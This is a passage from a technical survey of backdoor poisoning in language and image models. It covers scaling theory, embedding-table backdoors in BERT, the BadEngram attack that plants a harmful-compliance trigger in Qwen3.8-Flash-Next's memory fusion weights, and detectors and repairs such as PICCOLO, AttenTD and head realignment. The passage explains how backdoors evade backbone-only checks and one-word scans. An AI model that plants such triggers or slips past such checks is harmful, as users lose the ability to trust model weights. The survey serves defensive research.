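The linear model's 33% attack success on CIFAR-10 is close to its ordinary error rate, so the weaker trigger had little effect. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 97% for the feature-learning model and 85% for the linear one. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy, so the models also differed in some way that the theory leaves out. In two synthetic settings with a weak trigger, attack success was slightly higher for the linear model (9% against 8%, and 12% against 10%), although the text describes it as uniformly higher with feature learning.

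Another experiment compared two versions of the same neural network, one with frozen features and one with learned features. On all four datasets, the version with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every value of π.

### When the test trigger stays fixed

In this theory, a stronger trigger never hurts the attacker much, because the training and test triggers grow together. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the test trigger and varies the training trigger, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large but the trigger in a training image has no such limit. For linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, the attack success rate rises to a peak as the training trigger gets stronger, then declines.

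For squared-error training, they show that the weight on the trigger direction has the form Pα/(Q + Rα²), where P, Q and R do not depend on the trigger strength α used in training. The weight first grows with α because a stronger trigger affects the model more. When α is large, the weight shrinks roughly as 1/α because a small weight is enough to give a poisoned example the right score.

The linear model of Seddik and Seddik has a trigger weight of the same form. The table gives the weight for S = 1.5 and π = 1%. The last two columns show how much the trigger lowers a test input's score, which is the weight times the strength of the test trigger. For comparison, clean source inputs score about 0.69 on average.

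| Training trigger strength | Weight on trigger direction | Score reduction, test trigger equally strong | Score reduction, test trigger fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 1.66 | 0.08 |

The effect levels off near 1.69 when the training and test triggers match, but when the test trigger is fixed, it peaks at a training strength of about 14 and then fades. The two papers' accounts of what the model learns are consistent, but their conclusions about strong triggers differ because they hold different things constant.

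Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with the training trigger's strength. At a strength of zero, the poisoned examples are ordinary inputs with wrong labels, and they reduce the weight the model puts on the true signal. A strong trigger sets them apart from the clean data, so they interfere less. With unlimited data and a common loss such as the logistic loss, the model approaches one trained without the poisoned examples.

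The effect on accuracy depends on having limited data, because the weights then contain random errors, which swamp a weaker signal more easily. With unlimited data, a smaller weight on the signal does not matter by itself, since halving all the weights leaves every label unchanged. In a CIFAR-10 example with about three training examples per input dimension, random errors accounted for about 20% of the variance in the model's scores. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, so their model cannot show this rise in accuracy.

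In experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, logistic regression matched the theory closely. Flynn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with a poison fraction of 5% and a 2-by-2-pixel trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, its clean accuracy rose and its attack success rate peaked in the same way. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but the peak also occurs in at least one network that learns its features.

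### Directions in which clean data hardly vary

Real data vary more in some directions than in others. Seddik and Seddik's formulas depend on αT, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix of the inputs. If v is an eigenvector of Σ (a principal direction of variation) and the standard deviation along it is s, then T = 1/s, so the required trigger strength is proportional to s in both regimes. At π = 1%, the strengths of 25 and 6.0 in the earlier table become 50 and 12 when s is 2, and 0.25 and 0.06 when s is 0.01.

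Hidden triggers are therefore easiest for an attacker to use in directions where clean data hardly vary. This result, which follows from the paper's formula, contradicts its discussion section, which states that directions of large variance are easier. The image tests used the direction of greatest variance to represent a stealthy attacker, although this is the hardest choice according to the formula.

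Consistent with the formula, Flynn and colleagues prove that, with squared-error training, the model puts the most weight on a trigger that lies along the direction of lowest variance. They found the same in experiments with logistic regression and ResNet-18. Clean inputs barely vary in that direction, so the model can give it a large weight without changing their scores much.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had already proved a similar result for a broader range of learning methods. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs. For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, the best trigger for the attacker points in the direction of lowest variance. Even in that direction,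 the trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million multiplies the length by only about 1.4.

If clean data do not vary in some direction, such as yellow in the stop-sign example, any trigger in that direction, however small, succeeds in this sense. Wang, Kundu and colleagues argue from this result that triggers too faint for people to see can work because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

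In CIFAR-10 experiments with a *BadNets* patch, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the attack success rate from 87% to 99%. Three newer attacks, including WaNet, made larger changes than *BadNets* in low-variance dimensions, relative to the normal variation there.

The theory allows the input to be an embedding, such as the output of a network's feature layers, but it assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every input. A sticker that changes the same pixels in every photograph might not shift every embedding by the same vector. The analysis also does not determine what happens as the poison fraction approaches zero, which is the case the two scaling laws describe.

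### Spare capacity and a single poisoned example

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyzes when a backdoor is possible. It defines memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label in any combination while labelling clean data correctly. The linear classifier in the stop-sign example has spare capacity because clean data does not determine its weight on yellow. If clean signs came in every combination of red and yellow, labelling them all correctly would completely determine the boundary and leave no capacity for a backdoor.

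They show that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is above zero for the inputs that the allowed triggers can produce, and that none can succeed if it is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates these theorems, adds that an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once if the capacity is at least k.

This standard is strict because the classifier must be able to fit the clean and poisoned data perfectly. The Gaussian clusters of Seddik and Seddik overlap and vary in every direction, so a linear classifier has no spare capacity in this sense. Their attack still works because they allow some errors. When the trigger is strong, the attack needs only a slight tilt of the boundary, which lowers clean accuracy very little.

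Manoj and Blum calculate how many poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor when clean data leave some features unused. This number depends on the complexity of the classifier and the error rate the attacker will accept, but not on the amount of clean data. The poison fraction can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean data grow, without a stronger trigger. This is consistent with the scaling laws, because clean data have no variance in an unused direction, so the required trigger strength is zero.

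The same framework has results that help a defender. The margin is the distance between the boundary and the nearest clean examples. If triggers can be no larger than the margin, a learner required to keep that margin cannot fit a training set with enough poison, and the failure reveals a problem. Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain assumptions, training a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to finding the poisoned examples. This supports defences that filter the training data, such as spectral signatures.

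Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, reduce the number of poisoned examples to one. ReLU networks are built from units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The attacker in the theorem does not see any individual training example, but does know:

- a limit on the size of clean inputs and the number of training examples
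- the model's architecture, training method and range of outputs
- for ReLU networks, a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model. Under these conditions, a single poisoned example plants a backdoor that, with high probability, works on every triggered input. If the poisoned example lies in a direction that clean data do not use, the poisoned model gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. Otherwise, the example affects performance on clean inputs by an amount on the order of 1/n.

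An attacker who uses so little poison may need a very large poisoned example and trigger. The proof requires sizes that can exceed those of clean inputs by orders of magnitude, though smaller ones were enough in tests on seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest clean input, but the trigger was about four times as large. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could detect either one. Their proof for ReLU networks also requires very wide layers and weights that stay close to their starting values. They consider it most relevant to lazy training, so it provides little evidence about networks that learn their features.

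### Theory with attention

None of these models has attention, and each takes a single vector as input instead of a sequence of tokens. No published theory appears to solve poisoned training for a model with attention.

The nearest solved problem is detecting a weak signal in noise. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a classifier that must distinguish sequences containing a signal from sequences of pure noise. Each sequence has L tokens, each represented by a vector of random noise. In positive examples, a fixed signal vector is added to a few tokens at random positions.

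One way to detect a signal in a sequence of L tokens is to average the tokens and apply a linear classifier. If one token carries a signal of strength θ, averaging reduces the signal to θ/L but the noise only to about 1/√L, so θ has to grow in proportion to √L for the signal to remain detectable. Barnfield and colleagues prove that a classifier with a single attention layer can succeed when θ grows only in proportion to log L.

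The softmax function makes this possible. If one token has an attention score of s and the other L − 1 tokens have scores of zero, that token receives a share e^s/(e^s + L − 1) of the attention, which reaches one half when s = ln(L − 1). The required score rises from about 4.6 for 100 tokens to about 9.2 for 10,000 tokens, while √L rises from 10 to 100.

The attention layer's query vector, which determines the attention scores, can also be learned. Barnfield and colleagues prove that two steps of gradient descent are enough to turn it partly towards the hidden signal.

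A short trigger in a long document is likewise a small signal in mostly irrelevant text, so attention probably makes it easier to learn than averaging would. In this theory, however, the signal is what the classifier is supposed to learn, whereas a backdoored model must also perform a clean task that gives the same inputs different labels. The theory also has no poison fraction, so it cannot be used to derive a law like π^(−1/2) or π^(−1/4).

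## Text models: backdoors stored in learned embedding tables

In the theory so far, an attacker or a defender can change an input vector by any amount. A text model also computes with vectors, but a user can supply only the ones in its embedding table. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, there are 2^24,576 possible vectors, and only about 30,000 of them represent a token.

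Everything after the table lookup is continuous, so the decision boundary runs through the whole embedding space and a search can look for the smallest step across it. The search will usually end at a point that matches no word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the TrojAI contest, a sentence classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found a vector that produced the attacker's label on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that direct searches tend not to converge, or converge on invalid tokens, because real tokens are so sparse in the space.

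Another approach searches over mixtures of tokens, so that the result at least consists of entries from the table. Liu and colleagues tried this on the same model with a method called GBDA. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but the search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which do not form a word and worked on 70% of sentences. The search adjusted the three positions independently, and the method did not require the pieces to form a word.

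### How PICCOLO searches for words

PICCOLO adapts trigger inversion to text by searching over mixtures of whole words. It needs the model's parameters and up to 20 clean sentences per label. It inserts an unknown word into the sentences and represents that word as about 7,000 weights, one for each word in a dictionary of common words. If "film" has a weight of 0.7 and "ship" has 0.3, the model receives an embedding three-tenths of the way from "film" to "ship". These mixtures provide intermediate steps between words, which real text lacks, so an optimiser can adjust the weights gradually until the model assigns the sentences the label under test. All the pieces of a word share one weight, so "im", "men" and "sity" gain or lose weight together, and in the example the search found "immensity".

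If the trigger is a long phrase, the search may find only some of its words. PICCOLO therefore runs two tests on the words with the highest weights. The first inserts them singly and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair produces the label on more than 90% of the sentences.

The second test checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to one of the words. BERT places a special token at the start of each text, and the classifier uses that token's final vector as a summary of the whole text. PICCOLO trains a linear probe to tell from this summary vector whether a given word is present. Such probes also work on clean models, with over 90% average accuracy for 500 random words in an ordinary BERT, so PICCOLO also measures how much the classifier's scores change as each entry of the summary vector varies over its normal range. It then takes the dot product of the probe's weights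 and these sensitivities. A high value means that the classifier relies on the same entries that reveal the word.

One contest model with a seven-word trigger shows why the second test is useful. No single word or pair of words from the trigger activated the backdoor. Three of the words together did, but one of them ranked 330th in the search, and trying every set of three from the top 330 words would take about 5.9 million trials even if word order did not matter. One trigger word had a sensitivity total of 193, above the cut-off of 170. The highest total for a clean model in the same example was 119.

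Both tests use fixed cut-offs instead of comparing labels with one another, so they can be used on a classifier with only two labels, where the outlier test in Neural Cleanse cannot work. But Liu and colleagues chose the cut-offs empirically, and a different kind of model may need different ones.

### Results and later limits

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of which had backdoors. It reached an AUROC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers. On the test models from one TrojAI round, PICCOLO classified 90.7% correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.9% when the search used tokens instead of words, and to 76.9% without the sensitivity test.

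PICCOLO also detected some backdoors that have no fixed trigger word. An attack called Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, such as an opening subordinate clause. PICCOLO classified at least 90% of models correctly in each of six tests of this attack. The training sentences rewritten to have the trigger structure contained phrases such as "when you" far more often than the originals, so the models had learned to associate those phrases with the attacker's label. This made the backdoor easier to find than one that relied on sentence structure alone.

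When the trigger words were not in its 7,000-word dictionary, PICCOLO detected 58% of backdoored models in one test and 53% in another. A dictionary that included the triggers raised these rates to 83% and 87%, but the available hardware could not handle more than 21,000 words.

Later studies found harder cases for PICCOLO. *LMSanitator* reports that PICCOLO's search barely converges on task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before it is adapted to a task, so there is no target label to search for. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested how well PICCOLO recovers triggers from classifiers built on the newer language models Qwen3 and Flan-T5. PICCOLO's score never exceeded 6 out of 30 and was often zero. However, PICCOLO was designed to detect a backdoor from a partial trigger, so these scores do not measure its detection rate.

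### Backdoors in the embeddings of trigger words

Researchers had reason to search for individual trigger words because earlier attacks had put backdoors in the embeddings of such words. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a tampered version of BERT, which a user then fine-tunes on clean data. The attack altered the model's weights and gave a few rare trigger words new embeddings. Fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of words that rarely appear in the user's data, so a backdoor stored there tends to survive.

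The table shows the results after fine-tuning when the attacker had access to the user's dataset. The clean score is accuracy for the sentiment task and macro F1 for the other two. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Attacker's label | Attack success rate | Clean score, backdoored | Clean score, untampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | positive | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
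| Offensive posts | not toxic | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Email | not spam | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |

Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam was harder to attack because spam emails contain many strong signs of spam, which the trigger has to outweigh. When the attacker had only a similar dataset from another source, the attack still succeeded on all the film reviews and at least 96.7% of the offensive posts. On email, the success rate was 60.5%, and the clean score dropped to 68.8, which a user would notice.

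Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced the sentiment backdoor's success rate to 63.1%, but it also lowered an untampered model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. The success rate on offensive posts remained 100%. Under the same settings, new embeddings without the other alterations gave a success rate of 38.6% on film reviews, so the embeddings accounted for only part of the sentiment backdoor.

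Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that a single embedding can hold the whole backdoor. They changed one row of BERT's embedding table, which is 768 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. The results table covers models that users would run without further training.

| Dataset | Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, original |
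|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of short film reviews | 100% | 92.55% | 92.55% |
| IMDb | sentiment of long film reviews | 99.24% | 93.57% | 93.58% |
| Amazon | sentiment of product reviews | 100% | 97.00% | 97.03% |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 100% | 91.56% | 91.56% |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 100% | 91.38% | 91.41% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes because the model uses the altered row only when the text contains the trigger word. The tiny accuracy differences in the table presumably come from a few test texts that happen to contain the word. By comparison, when Yang and colleagues retrained the whole model on poisoned IMDb reviews, clean accuracy fell to 88.56%.

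If a word never appears in the clean text, that text doesn't determine the word's embedding, like the weight on yellow in the stop-sign example. An attacker can change the word's row in the embedding table to an unusual vector, which the rest of the network, left unchanged, then maps to the attacker's label.

The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates of 100% on SST-2 and 98.84% on IMDb. The success rate was lowest, at 73.11%, when the attacker had only short film reviews and the target model classified longer Amazon reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to text length. Attention is spread over more tokens in a longer text, which may explain why one altered embedding has less influence.

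Because a text model's vocabulary is finite, a defender can try every possible one-word trigger, which is not possible for images. Yang and colleagues recommend inserting each rare word into a small set of clean sentences and checking whether the model then gives them all the same label. Testing all 30,000 tokens in a vocabulary on 20 sentences takes 600,000 short runs. Kurita and colleagues similarly plotted each word's success rate as a trigger against its frequency. The actual triggers stood out as rare words with high success rates for film reviews and offensive posts, but less clearly for email, where the attack was weaker. This approach soon becomes impractical for longer triggers, since 30,000 tokens form 900 million ordered pairs.

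### Lookup tables inside the network

Some recent language models have a second learned table, which stores vectors for short sequences of tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced a version called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers reassembling common names and phrases from separate tokens, which a table could supply directly. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, than a model without the table that had the same size and used the same amount of computation.

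Engram works in three steps at each token position:

1. **Lookup.** The module takes the last two and the last three tokens. For "The Colosseum is in the city of", these might be "city of" and "the city of". A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic rule, converts each sequence into row numbers in several tables. The module joins the rows at those positions into one vector, e. Different sequences can share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share rows in all of them.
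2. **Gate.** The module compares e with the current vector in the residual stream, h, which already contains information from earlier in the text. It computes α = σ(h′·k′/√d), where k′ is a transformed and rescaled version of e, h′ is a rescaled version of h, and d is the length of these vectors. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A match score of 2 gives a gate of about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12.
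3. **Injection.** The module applies another learned transformation to e, multiplies the result by α, mixes in a little from nearby positions and adds the total to the residual stream. Later layers then read it along with everything else there.

The gate can suppress a row that does not fit the context, for instance when a phrase has two meanings. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory instead of keeping the whole table on expensive AI chips. Cheng and colleagues found that storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

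A large model with downloadable weights already uses this design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in lookup tables. The tables feed a single layer near the start of the network. The model's residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own memory gate.

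### BadEngram

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked in *BADENGRAM* whether a backdoor could sit entirely in such a memory module. The attack tampers with weights but leaves the backbone unchanged. It can alter table rows and the fusion weights, which transform, gate and inject the retrieved rows.

The first experiment used a transformer with 14.2 million parameters and an Engram module in each of its four layers. The artificial task was to sort sequences of 64 tokens into five classes according to the first token. The trigger was a run of six tokens that never occurred in ordinary data. Over three training runs, the attack success rate averaged 96.6%. Clean accuracy was 99.6%, and 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger received the attacker's label.

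To find out how the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues replaced one internal quantity at a time while leaving the trigger in the input, much as in activation patching. The table gives average success rates.

| Intervention | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Look up the rows for the matching clean input | 0.13% |
| Restore the original values in the retrieved rows | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger's positions | 0.32% |
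| Restore the module's original output around the trigger | 0.08% |
| Put the altered output around the trigger into a clean model | 70.8% |

The backbone still received the trigger tokens in all these runs, so the trigger had its effect through the memory module. The last row shows that the module's output near the trigger is enough to cause most of the attack. When Fogel and colleagues transferred the altered output at every position, the success rate returned to 96.6%. The clean and backdoored models differ only in the memory module, so they must behave identically after this full transfer, which makes the result less informative.

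In this model, the table lookup detects the trigger and the injected vector changes the answer. The gate, which controls how much of each retrieved row enters the residual stream, only needs to stay open enough to let the vector through. With the altered table rows in place, the original gates combined with the altered injected content gave a success rate of 95.1%, while the altered gates with the original content gave 8.9%. The average gate at the trigger's positions rose in one training run and fell in the other two.

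The lookup also makes the backdoor sensitive to word order. Reversing the six tokens reduced the success rate to 0.12%, because the reversed sequence selects different rows. Moving the intact trigger slightly had little effect. The first five tokens worked on 79.8% of inputs, the first four on 11.7% and the first token alone on 0.08%. A defender who inserted one word at a time, as Yang and colleagues recommend, would therefore probably miss such a backdoor.

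### The result in a large model

Fogel and colleagues then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next itself. They changed only fusion weights, which amount to 0.019% of the model's parameters, and left its tables unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They trained a separate backdoored version for each of two public sets of such requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested it on requests not used in training. They put every request inside a fixed jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get around refusals.

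| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These rates exclude answers in which the model agreed to help but supplied nothing harmful. Counting those answers would raise the AdvBench figure to 84.0%. A language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer disagreed with it on only two of the 165 from triggered, backdoored models. The samples are small, with standard errors of 4.7 percentage points for HarmBench and 6.8 for AdvBench. A second trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench, so this kind of attack can exceed the lower figure of 47.8%.

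Without the trigger, the backdoored AdvBench model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, while the original model answered 87. This difference could be due to chance, so a user who tested the backdoored model on everyday questions would have little reason to suspect it.

The evidence about the mechanism is weaker for Qwen than for the small model. Only the memory module's weights changed, so the new behaviour must come from there. But Fogel and colleagues did not repeat the replacement tests in Qwen, and the lookup, gate and injected content could contribute differently than in the small model. The table is unchanged, so the trigger retrieves the same values as in the original model, and the altered fusion weights must turn those values into something harmful.

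### Verifying the whole model

A defender who checks only the backbone would find nothing wrong with any of these models. Checking the tables as well would still miss the Qwen attack, because it changed only fusion weights. An attack on the small model also left every table row unchanged, and it succeeded 90.3% of the time. Fogel and colleagues note that companies may store large memory tables separately from the backbone and let more people or programs update them, which would give an attacker easier access.

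They built a verifier that checks every file before the model loads. The publisher computes a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs a list of all the digests. The list also records which version of the backbone each separate memory file belongs to. The user's computer verifies the signature, recomputes the digests and rejects the model if a file is missing, altered or unexpected. In a test on the full Qwen model, the verifier accepted the original and rejected the backdoored version.

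The signed list serves as the verifier's trusted reference, so the user does not have to keep a second copy of the 176-billion-parameter model. A match proves only that the files are the ones the publisher signed. The check would still pass if the publisher's model already contained a backdoor or if an attacker controlled the signing key. It would also miss changes to a table in memory after loading. Kurita and colleagues had noted the same limit when they recommended checksums for BERT, saying that users can trust the weights only as much as they trust the source.

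The check also helps little with a model that someone has legitimately fine-tuned or converted to another format, because the model's digests no longer match the original list. Whoever made the new version has to sign a new list, and the user has to trust that person too.

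## BERT classifiers: attention that concentrates on the trigger

A BERT classifier bases its answer on the final vector of the special token at the start of the text, so a trigger word elsewhere can affect the answer only through attention. In many backdoored BERT models, a few attention heads place almost all their weight on the trigger when it is present.

The softmax function makes it easy for a head to put most of its attention weight on the trigger. Suppose a head gives the trigger a scaled score of 4 and five other tokens a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the trigger receives 54.6/(54.6 + 5), or about 92% of the weight, and each of the other tokens receives less than 2%. The head's output is then almost the same whatever the other words are. In a longer text, with 200 other tokens scoring 0, the same trigger would receive only 21%.

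### Measurements in backdoored models

Lyu measured how strongly attention concentrates on the trigger in BERT sentiment classifiers, in work first published in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023). The measure is the average attention weight that a token receives from all the tokens in the text. The weights each token gives sum to 1, so a token in a 25-token text receives 0.04 on average.

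| Token measured | Clean models, all heads | Backdoored models, all heads | Clean models, top 1% of heads | Backdoored models, top 1% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, clean text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger, triggered text | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, triggered text | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Across all heads, average attention to the trigger roughly triples in backdoored models, but the standard deviation (0.172) is larger than the average, so the heads differ widely. The last two columns cover only the heads with the highest values. Selecting heads this way raises the figure for clean models too, so 0.890 should be compared with 0.210, not 0.04. On clean text, attention looks the same in clean and backdoored models, so a defender who inspects it on ordinary reviews will find nothing unusual.

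A separate study in the thesis covers 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers, 686 of them backdoored. The triggers were single characters, neutral words or short phrases. Lyu looked for heads in which many tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, then checked whether this focus moved to the trigger when it was added. In one review, a head focused on "brilliant" until the trigger word "entirely" was added, then on "entirely". The table gives the percentage of backdoored models, then of clean models, with at least one head whose focus moved to the trigger.

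| Head's focus in clean text | IMDb | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | 79 / 10 | 74 / 16 | 82 / 5 | 81 / 8 |
| Separators | 86 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 0 |
| Other words | 81 / 18 | 81 / 28 | 89 / 12 | 91 / 28 |

Separators are commas, full stops and the markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text. Heads that focus on separators best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because these heads almost never drift in a clean model. Most drifting heads were in the last three of the 12 layers.

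Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, used a simpler test that does not use a head's behaviour on clean text. A head counts as hijacked if enough tokens have their largest attention weight on the trigger. At least one head was hijacked in 92% of backdoored IMDb models and 8% of clean ones. The figures were 92% and 3% for Yelp, and 75% and 10% for SST-2, whose texts are much shorter. The numbers of models, accuracies and attack success rates match those in the thesis, so these are probably the same models and the result is not an independent replication.

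As a control in the 2022 paper, Lyu and colleagues inserted words other than the trigger into the same texts and measured the average distance over which each head attended. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply for the real trigger, especially in deeper layers, but not for the other words, so an unexpected word alone is not enough to produce the effect. They also found hijacked heads in image transformers.

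### Detectors based on attention

A defender does not know the trigger, so using the pattern to find a backdoored model requires a way to guess it. Lyu's detector, AttenTD, works in three steps:

1. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of 80 clean sentences and keeps any word that flips the label of 90% of them.
2. It builds candidate phrases from the five words that do most to push the model towards the wrong label.
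3. It inserts each remaining candidate again and flags the model if the focus of the heads drifts to it.

The third step is needed because some words and phrases can flip a clean model's labels too. AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of models correctly on the four datasets, while the best competing detector on each dataset reached 67% to 73%. Neural Cleanse scored 45% to 54%, about the same as guessing, as expected for a classifier with two labels.

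The test favoured AttenTD because the triggers and the detector's word list came from the same collection of neutral words. Lyu later tried AttenTD on ten attacks modified to train some heads to attend to the trigger. Its accuracy was 50% on seven and 67% on the other three. These models should have had especially concentrated attention, but AttenTD can detect it only after inserting something close to the trigger, and its word list did not cover rare letter combinations, long sentences or writing styles.

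A defender who checks each incoming text doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the text already contains it if someone is using the backdoor. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) scores every token in a text by multiplying two numbers. One is the total attention the token receives, averaged over all heads and layers, minus the average for the text. The other is the token's gradient, which measures how strongly the predicted label's score reacts to small changes in the token's embedding, divided by the average gradient.

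In a ten-token text, the average token receives a total attention of 1. A trigger that receives 4 and has five times the average gradient scores (4 − 1) × 5 = 15. An ordinary word that receives 1.2 and has 1.5 times the average gradient scores (1.2 − 1) × 1.5 = 0.3. If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, the defence changes a character or two in the suspicious token, which usually stops a trigger from working, and runs the model again.

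On BERT, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 82% or more. Zero is surprisingly low, since the defended models mislabelled 5% to 9% of clean texts and some such errors should produce the attacker's label. The defence did worst on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, where one attack still succeeded 20% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 82%. In a test on news articles, the combined score worked better than attention or gradients alone. All these attacks used individual words as triggers.

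### Heads that become alike

When several heads concentrate on the same token, their attention patterns also become more similar. For example, two heads might assign weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) to a four-word text. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap, is about 0.31. If a trigger is added and receives 92% of the weight in both heads, and the four words share the rest in the same proportions as before, the similarity rises above 0.99.

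Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, measured this in Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model. They compared how different heads attended to the prompt while the model generated its answer. The table shows the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of heads.

| Attack | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
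| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Hidden Killer (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

These figures compare clean and triggered prompts in backdoored models. A clean model given the same triggered prompts would be a better control, particularly for Hidden Killer, which rewrites the whole sentence.

The repair method of Jin and colleagues uses similarity to decide which heads to change. Each head gets a safety score of

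1 − [α × highest similarity to any other head + (1 − α) × importance],

where importance is a measure between 0 and 1 of how much the model's error depends on the head, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and an importance of 0.8 scores 0.11. If the cut-off is 0.3, the method treats that head as suspicious. A head with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 0.75 and counts as safe, because it is above 1 − 0.3.

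The defender next trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe heads, which stay frozen. This can harm ordinary performance, so the defender then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a high learning rate for the safe heads and a low one for the suspicious heads. The defender can repeat the cycle. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a triggered input to identify the suspicious heads, so in practice the repair starts only after somebody has used the backdoor.

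| Model and task | Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | BadNets | 99.7% | 11.2% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| BERT, sentiment | Hidden Killer | 94.2% | 15.7% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | BadNets | 88.7% | 25.6% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | Hidden Killer | 81.3% | 30.5% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
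| Mistral-7B, refusing requests | VPI | 98.5% | 15.1% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| Mistral-7B, changing the tone of answers | VPI | 87.3% | 20.3% | 95.0% | 90.2% |

The 11.2% for BERT is close to what ordinary errors would produce in a classifier that is right 91% of the time. The larger models kept more of the backdoor. GraCeFul, a defence that filters poisoned examples out of the training data, had lower attack success than the head-wise repair in five of six tests where the backdoor changed the tone of the answers. The head-wise repair did better in all six tests where the backdoor made the model refuse. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone affects word choice throughout an answer and so leaves less concentrated traces in attention.

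### Cause or symptom

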